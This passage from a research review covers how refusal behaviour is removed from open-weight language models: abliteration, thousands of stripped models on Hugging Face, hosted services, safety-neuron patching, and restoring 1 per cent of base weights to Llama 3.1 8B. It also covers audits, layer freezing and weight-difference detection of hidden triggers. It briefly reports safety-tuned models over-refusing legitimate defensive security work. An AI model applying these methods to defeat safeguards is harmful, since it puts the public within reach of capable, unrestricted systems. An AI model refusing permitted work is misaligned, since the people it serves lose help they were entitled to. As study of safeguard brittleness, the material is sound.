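In exploratory analysis, both edited models also used fewer words of doubt when explaining what might be wrong with their predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The Gemma change is tiny, but the contrast suggests that the same edit can have different side effects in different models.

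The study has narrower implications than its title suggests. It covers one task and two model families, and the same person made both abliterated versions. It also doesn't compare them with versions given an unrelated edit of similar size, so it can't show whether the optimism came from removing the refusal direction or from changing the weights at all.

A base model could still help reduce these side effects. Comparing its weights with the tuned model's might allow a more precise edit, which could preserve more of the tuned model's character even if ability scores were about the same with either edit.

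An edited model's willingness to answer is also weak evidence of the quality of its answers. Young cites a test in which removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 per cent, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The edit exposed abilities the model already had and added almost none, so the danger of an edited model depends mainly on how capable the original was.

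### Stripped models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has edited. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for names and descriptions that suggested the removal of safeguards, and by September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories with about 43.1 million recorded downloads. Their combined downloads are close to the 38.4 million for one popular tuned model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

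The repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts, but the top five received 60.6 per cent of downloads and the top 20 received 85.8 per cent. Many of these accounts seemed to belong to individuals who convert and republish models in bulk. The most common model size was about eight billion weights, small enough to fit on a mid-range gaming graphics card.

The figures are rough. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which could match models with their refusals intact, while the search would miss a stripped model with an ordinary name. Many repositories hold repackaged copies of the same model. Download counts do not measure the number of users either, because one person may download a model repeatedly, and a company may download it once and serve many customers.

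Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on harmful requests. The modified models complied with 74.1 per cent on average and the unmodified ones with 18.8 per cent. These averages compare different models, but the sample includes some models in both their original and modified forms. Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 4 per cent of requests before abliteration and 67 per cent after it, and Qwen 2.5 32B went from 12 to 82 per cent. Compliance among the modified models ranged from 35 to 96 per cent, so a label like "uncensored" does not guarantee that a model will comply. The modified models also returned more empty or nonsensical replies, which Sokhansanj attributes to instability caused by the edits.

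Later counts used narrower definitions than the search that found 8,608 models in 2025, so their lower totals do not imply a decline. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models outnumbered those whose safeguards were removed by other methods. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could...* (2026), a report for the publication Transformer, found that by July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

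Removing refusals also takes less skill than it used to. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once needed a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that now anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can do it. That is probably true only of small models. For larger ones, copies with the refusals already removed matter more, because someone who downloads one needs hardware to run it but doesn't need to know how to edit it.

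Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and in October 2026 it removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found similar models still available, and Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently. Removal from one platform may achieve little. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that keeps copies of open models in case the originals disappear. Of the 33 entries in its public catalogue, 23 were abliterated models. All the source repositories were still on Hugging Face at the start of December.

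### Selling access

Some companies now sell access to models with their refusals removed. In September 2026, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a service based on GLM-5.3. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model...*, the company markets it for offensive security work, testing AI agents and red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

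*Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains that the company runs the edited model itself and charges for access, rather than offering the weights for download. Customers therefore need neither the expertise to edit a large model nor the hardware to run it. But a hosted service can apply safeguards outside the weights. The startup told Gizmodo that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

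The company says on its website that the edit doesn't change the model's reasoning or coding ability. The early ability tests partly support this, but Fafuła's results suggest that the edit may change other things. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

### The case for models that do not refuse

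Security work is the most common justification for stripped models. Defenders need to analyse malicious code and reproduce attacks, so their requests can look much like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied refusals during a sanctioned cyber-defence competition and found that safety training led models to refuse legitimate defensive work. Telling a model that the user had permission did not reliably reduce refusals, and sometimes seemed to make them more likely.

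Schwartz told WYSU that models without safeguards can help catch bad actors and support security research. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, said that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. He was also troubled by how cheerfully some abliterated models encouraged people who described violent plans.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, regards AI models as tools like search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what the models may discuss. Weidmann argues that the powerful will keep their power permanently if only they have unrestricted models.

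*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the Transformer story, reports Weidmann's claim that most demand for models stripped of refusals comes from legitimate research. Outsiders can't easily check this because people run the models on their own machines. The evidence of misuse is equally thin. NPR's examples include a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, and a crime forum user who recommended a removal tool to someone planning scam calls.

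Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that distributing models without safeguards to everyone is different. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and points out that a developer loses control of a model after releasing it.

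The security case supports fewer refusals for particular people doing particular work, but not obviously a model that also helps with fraud and harassment. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, has called for a middle way in which users can customise models without removing every safeguard. Abliteration is poorly suited to this because it removes a component shared by many kinds of refusal. Researchers have tested whether restoring a small share of the base model's weights removes refusals more selectively.

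## Patching activations from a safety-tuned model into its base

A base model gives much safer answers when researchers replace the activations of about 5 per cent of its neurons with those of a safety-tuned version. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed this for Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The paper did not test whether the reverse patch, from the base model into the tuned one, removes the tuned model's safety. Later research gives reasons both for and against expecting that to work.

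A neuron in this study is one unit in a feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every word separately. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the running total that later layers take as input. Llama 2 7B has about 352,000 such neurons and Gemma 7B about 688,000.

### Ranking neurons by change

Chen and colleagues made their own tuned models. They first trained each base model on conversations between people and chatbots, which gave an instruction-tuned version. They then trained that version to prefer the less harmful of two replies, which gave a safety-tuned version.

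Both stages of tuning left the original weights unchanged and learned only one multiplier for each neuron, which scales the neuron's activation up or down. The number of multipliers is about 0.005 per cent of the number of weights in Llama 2. Because the pattern that each neuron adds never changes, the neuron has the same meaning in all three versions, and a difference in its activation is easy to interpret.

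To find the neurons that safety training had affected most, the researchers had the instruction-tuned model answer a set of prompts. They then ran both that model and the safety-tuned model on the same prompts and answers, recording every neuron's activation at each word of the answer. They used the same answers for both models because different wording alone could have changed the activations.

Each neuron's score is the square root of its average squared difference in activation between the two models. Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out. A neuron that is 0.5 higher on one word and 0.5 lower on the next scores 0.5, although its average difference is zero.

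Few neurons changed much. In Llama 2, only 876 had a change score above 0.1. The ranking was also stable. When the researchers repeated the training five times with different random seeds, the sets of top neurons overlapped by more than 95 per cent. But a high score shows only that a neuron's activation changed, which could be a side effect of training, so the researchers used patching to test whether the change affects the model's answers.

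### Patching at every word

Activation patching usually tests only a model's next word. The safety of an answer depends on many words, and a single patch would directly influence only the first. The stored activations would also no longer match the text once that word was added.

Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the patch for each word of the answer. They ran the safety-tuned model on the text so far and stored the activations of the chosen neurons. They then ran the less safe model on the same text, with the stored activations in place of its own, to generate the next word. They added that word to the text and repeated these steps until the answer ended. The less safe model's other neurons ran normally.

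The patch stays on for the whole answer, so the results do not show how much of the effect comes from the opening words, where Qi and colleagues found the largest differences between tuned and base models. A patch that only made the model begin with a refusal might produce much of the same effect.

### How much safety the patch restored

A separate model gave each answer a cost score. Lower scores are safer, and the study counted answers scoring above zero as harmful. The table gives average scores on one set of harmful requests, with 20,000 neurons patched. That is 5.7 per cent of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 per cent in Mistral and 2.9 per cent in Gemma.

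| Model | Base | Base, patched | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, patched | Safety-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2 | -7.2 | -2.4 | -12.0 | -11.8 |
| Mistral 7B | -1.6 | -9.4 | -7.6 | -13.3 | -13.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.1 | -8.1 | -8.2 | -12.6 | -13.6 |

The study's best-known claim is that patching these neurons restores over 90 per cent of safety performance. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a later version of the paper, repeats the claim. The figure fits the instruction-tuned models if one divides the patched score by the safety-tuned score, which gives 93 per cent for Gemma. But Gemma's instruction-tuned version already scores 60 per cent by the same calculation before any patching.

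A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the two versions the patch closes. In the instruction-tuned models, it closed all of the gap for Llama 2, 97 per cent for Mistral and 81 per cent for Gemma. On three other sets of harmful requests, the share ranged from 67 to 104 per cent. In the base models in the table, the patch closed about two-thirds of the gap. The effect is large by either measure, but the base models remained clearly less safe than the safety-tuned ones.

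Patching 20,000 randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. The effect shrank quickly as groups of 20,000 came from further down the ranking, so the result depends on which neurons are patched. The patch did little harm to the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

The cost score measures whether an answer is safe, not whether the model refused. An answer that isn't a refusal can be safe because it gives sensible advice or, with a base model, because it is off topic. The score agreed fairly well with GPT-4's ratings. The correlation was -0.77, which is negative because safer answers get lower cost scores but higher GPT-4 ratings.

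### What the light tuning guarantees

Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons already exist in base models and that safety training makes use of them. This result was almost inevitable for these models because the tuning method could only turn existing neurons up or down. It could not create new ones or alter the attention components that move information between words. For the same reason, patching every neuron would have reproduced the safety-tuned model exactly. The more informative finding is that patching about 5% of the neurons was enough to achieve most of the effect.

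Ordinary post-training slightly changes most of a model's weights, including those that determine what each neuron responds to and what it adds. Chen and colleagues say they do not know how these changes would affect their findings. Their safety-tuned Llama 2 was nearly as safe as Meta's chat version, which scored -13.97, but the two models could behave similarly even if tuning changed their weights in different ways.

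Other research on preference training found a more diffuse effect. An earlier explanation held that such training makes models less toxic by dampening a few neurons that promote toxic language. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that those neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the reduction. The rest came from shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. The results do not directly conflict, because the patching study chose neurons by how much they changed and this one chose them by their link to toxic language. But a set as large as 20,000 neurons could capture much of a diffuse change without being a dedicated safety mechanism.

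### Reversing the experiment

Chen and colleagues came closest to the reverse experiment when they studied the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. They trained another version of each model to prefer helpful replies and found about 15,000 neurons that ranked highly for both safety and helpfulness training. They then patched those neurons' activations from the helpfulness-tuned model into the safety-tuned one.

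The safety-tuned models became more helpful but less safe, with cost scores rising by 9.7 in Llama 2, 7.4 in Mistral and 2.8 in Gemma. If the models started from the safety-tuned scores in the table, Llama 2 and Mistral ended up about as unsafe as their instruction-tuned versions, while Gemma kept most of its safety. Activations from a less safe related model can therefore undo safety training, at least when the tuning is this light.

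The donor in that experiment was a helpful assistant, which a base model is not. The neurons that matter for safety largely overlap with those that matter for helpfulness, so replacing their activations with the base model's would probably disturb both. The resulting model might refuse less but also follow instructions less well, and the study does not show that anyone can use these neurons to remove safety without also reducing helpfulness.

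A patch that adds safety shows that the patched neurons are sufficient to produce it, but removing safety requires disabling every mechanism that could produce it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found backup mechanisms in ten models that process both text and images. A single search found only 38 to 78 per cent of the neurons they eventually identified, because some became important only after others were disabled.

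Li and colleagues disabled all the neurons they had found for text, an average of 88 per model. This reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search and by 2 to 21 points on a different set. In some models, the change mostly removed stock refusal phrases without changing whether the model refused. They found and disabled the neurons using only the tuned models, so the reductions did not depend on having a base model.

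Other evidence suggests that removing refusal is easier than restoring it. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) compared runs in which a model answered a question with matched runs in which it refused. Patching activations at a single position was enough to make the model answer, but restoring a coherent refusal took patches across a much wider stretch of text. When the researchers replaced the instruction to refuse with one to give a wrong answer, patching one position was enough to switch the behavior either way, so the asymmetry seems specific to refusal. If it holds for safety training too, Chen and colleagues succeeded at the harder task. But this experiment patched between runs of the same model and used an instruction to refuse, which may work differently from refusal learned in post-training.

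The closest test of copying activations from an original model into its tuned version is *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong. It started with a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice. Patching in 17 attention components from the original raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, close to the original's 30. A similar patch in Llama 3.1 8B raised the number from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

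Here the original model was the safe one, so the patch restored good behaviour. The principle is the same as in the reverse inference, since activations from before a round of training undid much of what that training had added. But the originals were instruction-tuned models that could already hold a conversation, and the bad advice came from a small add-on to frozen weights. According to the post, the safe behaviour may still have been present but "outvoted", and the method would probably not work on a fully retrained model.

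It also shows that a multiple-choice test alone can wrongly suggest that adding a direction installs a behaviour. Adding a direction associated with the bad advice to the original Qwen model almost erased its preference for safe options in a multiple-choice test, from 25.1 to -0.2. But with the same change, 9 of 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 of 15 after adding a random direction of equal size.

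The reverse inference is therefore plausible for lightly tuned models. It remains untested for the tuned models that developers release, and there is also reason to doubt it because their layers may have changed together in ways that make activations from the base a poor fit.

### Mixing the layers of released models

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tested how well the layers of released base and tuned models fit together. Zhou split each model about 60 per cent of the way through and combined the earlier layers of each version with the later layers of both, which gave the two original models and two hybrids.

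For each prompt, both models continued the same text until their predictions for the next word differed. Zhou then measured how much higher each combination of earlier and later layers scored the tuned model's word than the base model's, using the raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. If the later layers contained a change that worked on its own, swapping them in should have had the same effect whichever model supplied the earlier layers.

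Across five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion weights, the tuned model's later layers shifted the score towards its preferred word by 2.44 when they followed its own earlier layers, but by only 0.76 when they followed the base model's. The tuned model's preferred word became the top choice in 51 per cent of cases with its own earlier layers and 22 per cent with the base model's. The later layers had learned to use something that the tuned model's earlier layers supplied.

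The size of a change does not indicate whether it depends on earlier layers. The later layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, shifted the score on maths prompts about as much after the base model's earlier layers (3.43) as after OpenMath2's own (3.28). In most of the general assistants made from the same base, the later layers' effect depended heavily on the assistant's own earlier layers.

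Zhou also showed that training can create this dependence without changing what a model learns to write. Two versions of a model learned identical answers in four formats, one from instructions in ordinary language and the other from instructions in invented code words. In all six comparisons, the version trained on code words depended more on its own earlier layers, probably because it first had to decode the instructions.

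Only a quarter of the prompts for the five pairs concerned safety, and Zhou measured single words rather than whole answers, so the experiment does not show how patching would affect refusal. Its results do fit Sun and colleagues' warning that a component can look decisive under patching even when its signal originates earlier. If changing a tuned model's later layers stops it from refusing, that shows where someone can interrupt refusal, but the earlier layers may have done much of the computation.

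### Different training, different locations

The location of refusal in a model also varies with how a developer trains the model to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They used activation patching to map refusal after three kinds of training: imitating safe replies, imitating replies that first reason about safety, and learning to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones.

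In Llama, the most influential component after plain imitation training was an attention component that suppressed refusal. After training on reasoning, the most influential component was a feed-forward block that promoted refusal, and after preference training, influence was spread over many blocks. In Gemma, all the components had similar influence after plain imitation and preference training, so none stood out as a target. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the most influence after all three kinds of training. The influential components in one tuned model are therefore a poor guide to those in another, even if both models come from the same base.

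Nguyen and colleagues also found that pushing activations towards refusal reduced attacks more in the layers where harmful and harmless requests produced the most distinct activations than in the layers where patching had the largest effect. In the version of Gemma trained on reasoning, attacks succeeded 18.8 percentage points less often after the change in the first set of layers and 5.8 points less often after the change in the second. For Qwen after plain imitation training, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points.

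Some of the maps were also unstable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their prompts, the rankings of components in the preference-trained Gemma had an average correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order every time. All nine models had eight or nine billion weights, so larger models may give different results.

Studies that use other methods locate safety in different parts of the network. Chen and colleagues found safety neurons mainly in the later layers of Llama 2 and Mistral but in the first and last layers of Gemma. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found most of theirs in attention components and the first several layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two safety-trained models with less safe relatives and pointed to feed-forward blocks and the middle of the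 network. The number of neurons also varies widely, from the 20,000 that Chen and colleagues patched to the 88 or so that Li and colleagues disabled.

Some of this disagreement reflects different models and training. The rest comes from the methods, because the neurons that changed most in training are not necessarily the ones that respond most to harmful requests or the ones whose removal most reduces refusals. In the medical experiment on LessWrong, the components whose weights had changed most were slightly less likely than others to affect the advice (correlation of -0.17).

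Patching activations from the base model into the tuned one would be an awkward way to remove refusals even if it worked, because both models must be in memory and process every word. Abliteration, by contrast, produces a single edited model. Copying some of the base model's weights into the tuned one would also avoid running both models, since the change would be permanent.

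## Returning 1 per cent of Llama's weights to their base values

Arora and colleagues returned 1 per cent of the weights in Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B to their base values, and the model almost stopped refusing while keeping nearly all of its ability. The experiment, done at Stanford and published in September 2026, is the most direct evidence that a published base model can help someone remove the safeguards from its tuned version. How much it helps is less clear, because abliteration works almost as well without the base model, and a form of retraining worked better on a smaller Llama.

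### Finding the part that carries refusal

The difference between the tuned and base weights produces instruction-following, conversation and refusal together. Arora and colleagues asked whether some part of that difference produces refusal and little else. If so, restoring only that part to its base values would leave a capable assistant that does not refuse.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so they ranked parts of the difference between the base and tuned weights by how restoring them to their base values changed the model's answers. A part ranks high if restoring it makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Each part is a row of a weight table, usually a few thousand weights that belong to one neuron.

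Testing the parts one at a time would miss many of their combined effects. If either of two components can trigger a refusal, restoring only one changes nothing because the other still works. Both then look irrelevant, even though restoring them together ends the refusals. Parts can also interfere with each other. *Localizing Safety Alignment* moved weights in the opposite direction, from a safety-tuned model into a less safe relative, one block of feed-forward layers at a time. The model refused 64 of 100 harmful requests with six of the seven blocks moved and 61 with all seven.

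The Stanford ranking therefore reflects the effect of restoring many parts together, in sets of many sizes. Because it is a single ordered list, the top 1 per cent includes the top 0.5 per cent, and a researcher can work down it and measure how refusals and abilities change. The ranking gave no credit for keeping the model's arithmetic or general knowledge, although an incoherent reply to a harmful request would have scored badly.

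### Results for Llama 3.1 8B

Two of the five tests measured harmful compliance. StrongREJECT, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), scores replies to forbidden requests by how much useful information they give. A judge records whether the model refused and rates how convincing and specific the reply was, using a rubric that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints. A vague or confused reply scores low even if it isn't a refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tests refusal more directly, and the table shows the percentage of its unsafe requests that the model fulfilled.

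The other three tests measured ability. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. IFEval checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions, such as summarising a text in fewer than four sentences. MMLU is the broad multiple-choice exam described earlier.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 2.6 | 27.1 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
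| Tuned, 1% of weights restored | 84.0 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| Tuned, abliterated | 68.6 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 68.6 |
| Tuned, retrained to comply | 71.5 | 92.9 | 83.5 | 71.5 | 67.8 |
| Base model with a helpful prompt | 52.7 | 86.2 | 4.0 | 27.5 | 67.6 |

The restored model scored highest on both tests of harmful compliance. Its arithmetic score fell by 1.5 points and its instruction-following score by 3, drops small enough to be due to chance given the number of questions. Its MMLU score hardly changed.

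The choice of weights matters as well as the number. When the researchers picked the 1 per cent with an older method of estimating each part's influence, the model still fulfilled 95.8 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests, but it lost much of its ability to follow instructions, and its IFEval score fell to 47.5.

The model refused less as more of its weights were restored. With 0.1 per cent restored, it scored about 20 on StrongREJECT and fulfilled 62 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests. In the sample answers that Arora and colleagues published, it gave advice on political propaganda after a disclaimer but still declined to explain money laundering. With 0.5 per cent restored, it scored 78 on StrongREJECT and fulfilled 97 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests, already slightly above abliteration's results, and showed no clear loss of ability.

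Restoring all the weights brought the StrongREJECT score back down to about 5. The model was then the base model in a chat format it had never learned, and in the samples it repeated the harmful requests instead of answering them. The base model in the table scores much higher because its prompt was designed to draw out helpful answers. A low score for harmful compliance can therefore mean either that a model refuses or that it is too poor an assistant to help.

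### The smaller model

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, restoring 2 per cent of its weights. The retrained version in this table is the best of three they made from the tuned model.

| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 4.3 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 48.6 | 43.6 |
| Tuned, 2% of weights restored | 75.8 | 99.6 | 28.5 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
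| Tuned, abliterated | 70.2 | 95.8 | 32.0 | 49.4 | 43.4 |
| Tuned, retrained to comply | 89.3 | 99.8 | 27.5 | 50.8 | 43.2 |
| Base model with a helpful prompt | 58.9 | 92.7 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 29.1 |

The main finding held up. Restoring a small share of the weights removed nearly all refusals and left the model about as capable as before. But retraining, which did not need the base model, produced more useful answers to forbidden requests and reduced capability no more than restoring the weights did.

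The result for the larger model is less convincing because the 8B comparison omits the retraining method that did best at 1B. The only retrained 8B model came from a different method, which at 1B had scored 78.7 on StrongREJECT and cut the IFEval score to 36.6. The restored 8B model may have come first partly because the stronger method was left out.

### What the base model adds

With the right prompt, the base model of Llama 3.1 8B fulfils 86 per cent of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. But it is a poor assistant, and its answers to forbidden requests are less useful than the restored model's. Someone with both the base and tuned models can combine the base model's compliance with the tuned model's ability, and a stripped model is dangerous because it has both. This combination is harder to get than it sounds, because *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that jailbreaks that bypass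 a model's safety training tend to reduce its capabilities.

Abliteration produces much the same combination using only the tuned model. The abliterated 8B model fulfilled all but 3.6 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests, so restoring base weights could have removed few further refusals.

The restored model's lead on StrongREJECT is larger, at 15 points, which suggests that the lead comes more from fuller or more specific answers than from fewer refusals. However, Arora and colleagues built the ranking with StrongREJECT's own judge and other questions from the same collection, so the ranking may have favoured whatever that judge scores highly. This is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the retrained 8B model had the same advantage and scored only 71.5. SORRY-Bench is the fairer comparison because it played no part in the ranking, and the restored model led by 3 points on it.

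The figure of 1 per cent has little bearing on misuse. Abliteration changed 27.6 per cent of the weights in the same model, but both edited files are the same size and run the same way. Finding the right 1 per cent also took computing on a similar scale to retraining, whereas abliteration needs little more than a comparison of average activations.

It is also uncertain whether the base values are necessary. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Meta's Llama 2 chat models that mattered for safe answers but not for general ability, and found a set of about 3 per cent. Setting those weights to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from zero to over 90 per cent, with only a mild loss of ability, and did not require the base models. The Stanford experiment showed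 that restoring the chosen weights works, but it did not compare base values with zeros or any other replacement. A person with only the tuned model might be able to disable the same weights in another way.

Arora and colleagues present their result as evidence of the risk of releasing a base model without safeguards alongside a safety-tuned version. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Emulated Disalignment* that people could use such a pair to reverse the effect of the safety training. The warning is sound in principle, because a base model gives people more ways to tamper with the tuned one, and the new method scored best at 8B. But for these two models, withholding the base would have protected very little, because other methods had already removed nearly all the refusals.

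Both are small models from the Llama 3 family, which Meta released in 2024. A stronger test would use a tuned model that still refuses many requests after abliteration. A large gain from restoring that model's weights would be good evidence for the warning.

The method also depends on a base model that complies with harmful requests. The base version of Qwen3.5 9B refused nearly every harmful request in the test by Peng and colleagues, although Arora and colleagues write that base models do not refuse. Returning a tuned model's weights to their base values might remove much less of its refusal behaviour if the base model also refuses.

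The edit is more selective than a full return to the base model because it preserves most abilities, but it does not distinguish between kinds of harm. The edited model fulfils 99.3 per cent of a broad set of unsafe requests, so it keeps almost none of its safeguards and is not the middle way that Arditi called for. Some refusals survived when only 0.1 per cent of the weights were restored, although nobody had selected which refusals would remain.

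The Stanford tests did not check whether restoring weights preserves a model's character better than abliteration does.

### Auditing a safeguard before release

A developer can use the same kind of ranking to audit a safeguard before release. It has both sets of weights, so it can measure the smallest share of the weight difference that must be reversed to remove refusals while keeping the model useful. If that share is 1 per cent, the safeguard is concentrated enough for a small edit to defeat it. Outsiders need both models to run this check, so withholding the base model to prevent tampering also reduces independent scrutiny to some extent.

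In 2024, Wei and colleagues similarly suggested that the share of weights critical to safety could be used alongside red teaming to measure how brittle a model's safeguards are. Their measure requires only the tuned model.

Such measurements are useful because a released model's refusal rate is weak evidence of how it will behave after someone alters it. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators need to tamper with open-weight models themselves to judge the real-world risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning.

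### Why so small a share can be enough

Post-training may add little to a model's ability to recognize harmful requests, because the base model can already distinguish them from harmless ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained simple classifiers to separate the two using a model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.91 to 0.94 for three base models and 0.95 to 0.98 for their tuned versions. If recognition comes from pretraining, an edit only has to break the link between recognition and refusal.

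Adding refusal to a model requires changing far more of the network than removing it does. *Localizing Safety Alignment* also tested a pair of models based on Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of 30 harmful requests that the safety-tuned model refused and the base model answered. Moving all the feed-forward weights into the base model produced between 4 and 21 refusals per set, while moving any single block of four layers produced at most 2. A safeguard can therefore depend on many parts of a model and still fail when someone disables a few of them.

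The two studies partly agree on where those parts are. In the 8B model, the weights ranked highest in the Stanford study came disproportionately from the second quarter of the layers, and the block that *Localizing Safety Alignment* found most important lies in the same region. But *Localizing Safety Alignment* attributed refusal mainly to feed-forward weights, while some attention weights also ranked highly in the Stanford study. In the 1B model, the highest-ranked weights showed little concentration in any region.

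Fine-tuning may often concentrate a behaviour in a small share of the weight changes, so a low percentage does not necessarily mean that the developer did a poor job. Arora and colleagues also fine-tuned models to adopt habits such as British spelling or pirate speech, and less than 1 per cent of the resulting weight difference was usually enough to reproduce the habit. An audit would be more informative if it compared refusal with other behaviours, or one version of a model with the next.

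### Spreading refusal out

Developers may be able to make refusal less concentrated by varying how the refusals in their training examples begin. Labunets measured concentration with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of changes is spread. For the first words of the refusals, stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common first word. It is 10 if ten first words are equally common, and 1 if every refusal begins with the same word, in which case the examples tend to push the model in a single direction.

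In experiments with OLMo 2 1B, when refusals opened in more varied ways, they were also spread over more directions, and removing a single direction (abliteration) had less effect. These experiments covered only one very small model. Varied openings might offer less protection against an edit that restores base weights, because such an edit is not limited to one direction.

Spreading refusal out may also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Nguyen and colleagues found refusal evenly spread in two versions of Gemma 2 9B. The one trained by imitation refused 36 per cent of harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, and the one trained on preferences refused 32 per cent. The version trained on written reasoning about safety, where refusal was less evenly spread, refused only 0.8 per cent. Across the three models they studied, no training method spread refusal out while also preserving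 ability and letting developers correct safety behaviour through small edits.

### Protecting the weights an audit finds

Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified as safeguards to protect them from change, but the safeguards withstood only minor retraining. They suspect that retraining creates new routes around the original mechanism.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They located the layers from which each model could recover its refusals, then froze every layer up to that depth. Deliberate retraining on harmful examples still nearly eliminated refusals in all six, because it disabled refusal in the later layers instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, they froze 18 of the 32 layers, and retraining still cut the refusal rate from over 90 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

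Freezing did help against accidental loss of safeguards. When 5 per cent of the data for an ordinary task was harmful, the frozen Llama model still learned the task and kept refusing 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests. When 15 per cent was harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent. Freezing could protect the customers of a company that retrains models for them, since the company decides which weights may change. It doesn't protect a downloaded model, because the new owner can unfreeze any layer.

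Locating refusal in a model's weights can also help developers add it in a way that others can inspect. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) made six tuned Llama and Gemma models refuse more requests in chosen categories by changing at most 5 per cent of their weights. The edited models refused between 14 and 93 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the model and category, and between 0.6 and 12.8 per cent of harmless ones. Anyone with the original and edited files can check which weights changed and by how much.

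## Reading hidden and unlearned behaviour from weight differences

Comparing a tuned model's weights with those of its base can expose hidden behaviour as well as help someone remove a safeguard. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the comparison mainly for defence in *Watch the Weights*. Their tool, WeightWatch, searches the weight difference for newly trained behaviour without needing any of the training data. It caught nearly every use of a hidden trigger in most of the models they tested. It also partly recovered knowledge that developers had tried to remove, so the published weights can help attackers as well as auditors.

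### Splitting a weight difference into directions

Each table of weights turns one list of activations into another. The weight difference for a table shows how fine-tuning changed its output for any given input. Suppose fine-tuning changes a table of four weights by the amounts in the first column:

| | Weight difference | Strongest part | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.05, -0.05 |
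| Bottom row | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.45 | -0.05, 0.05 |

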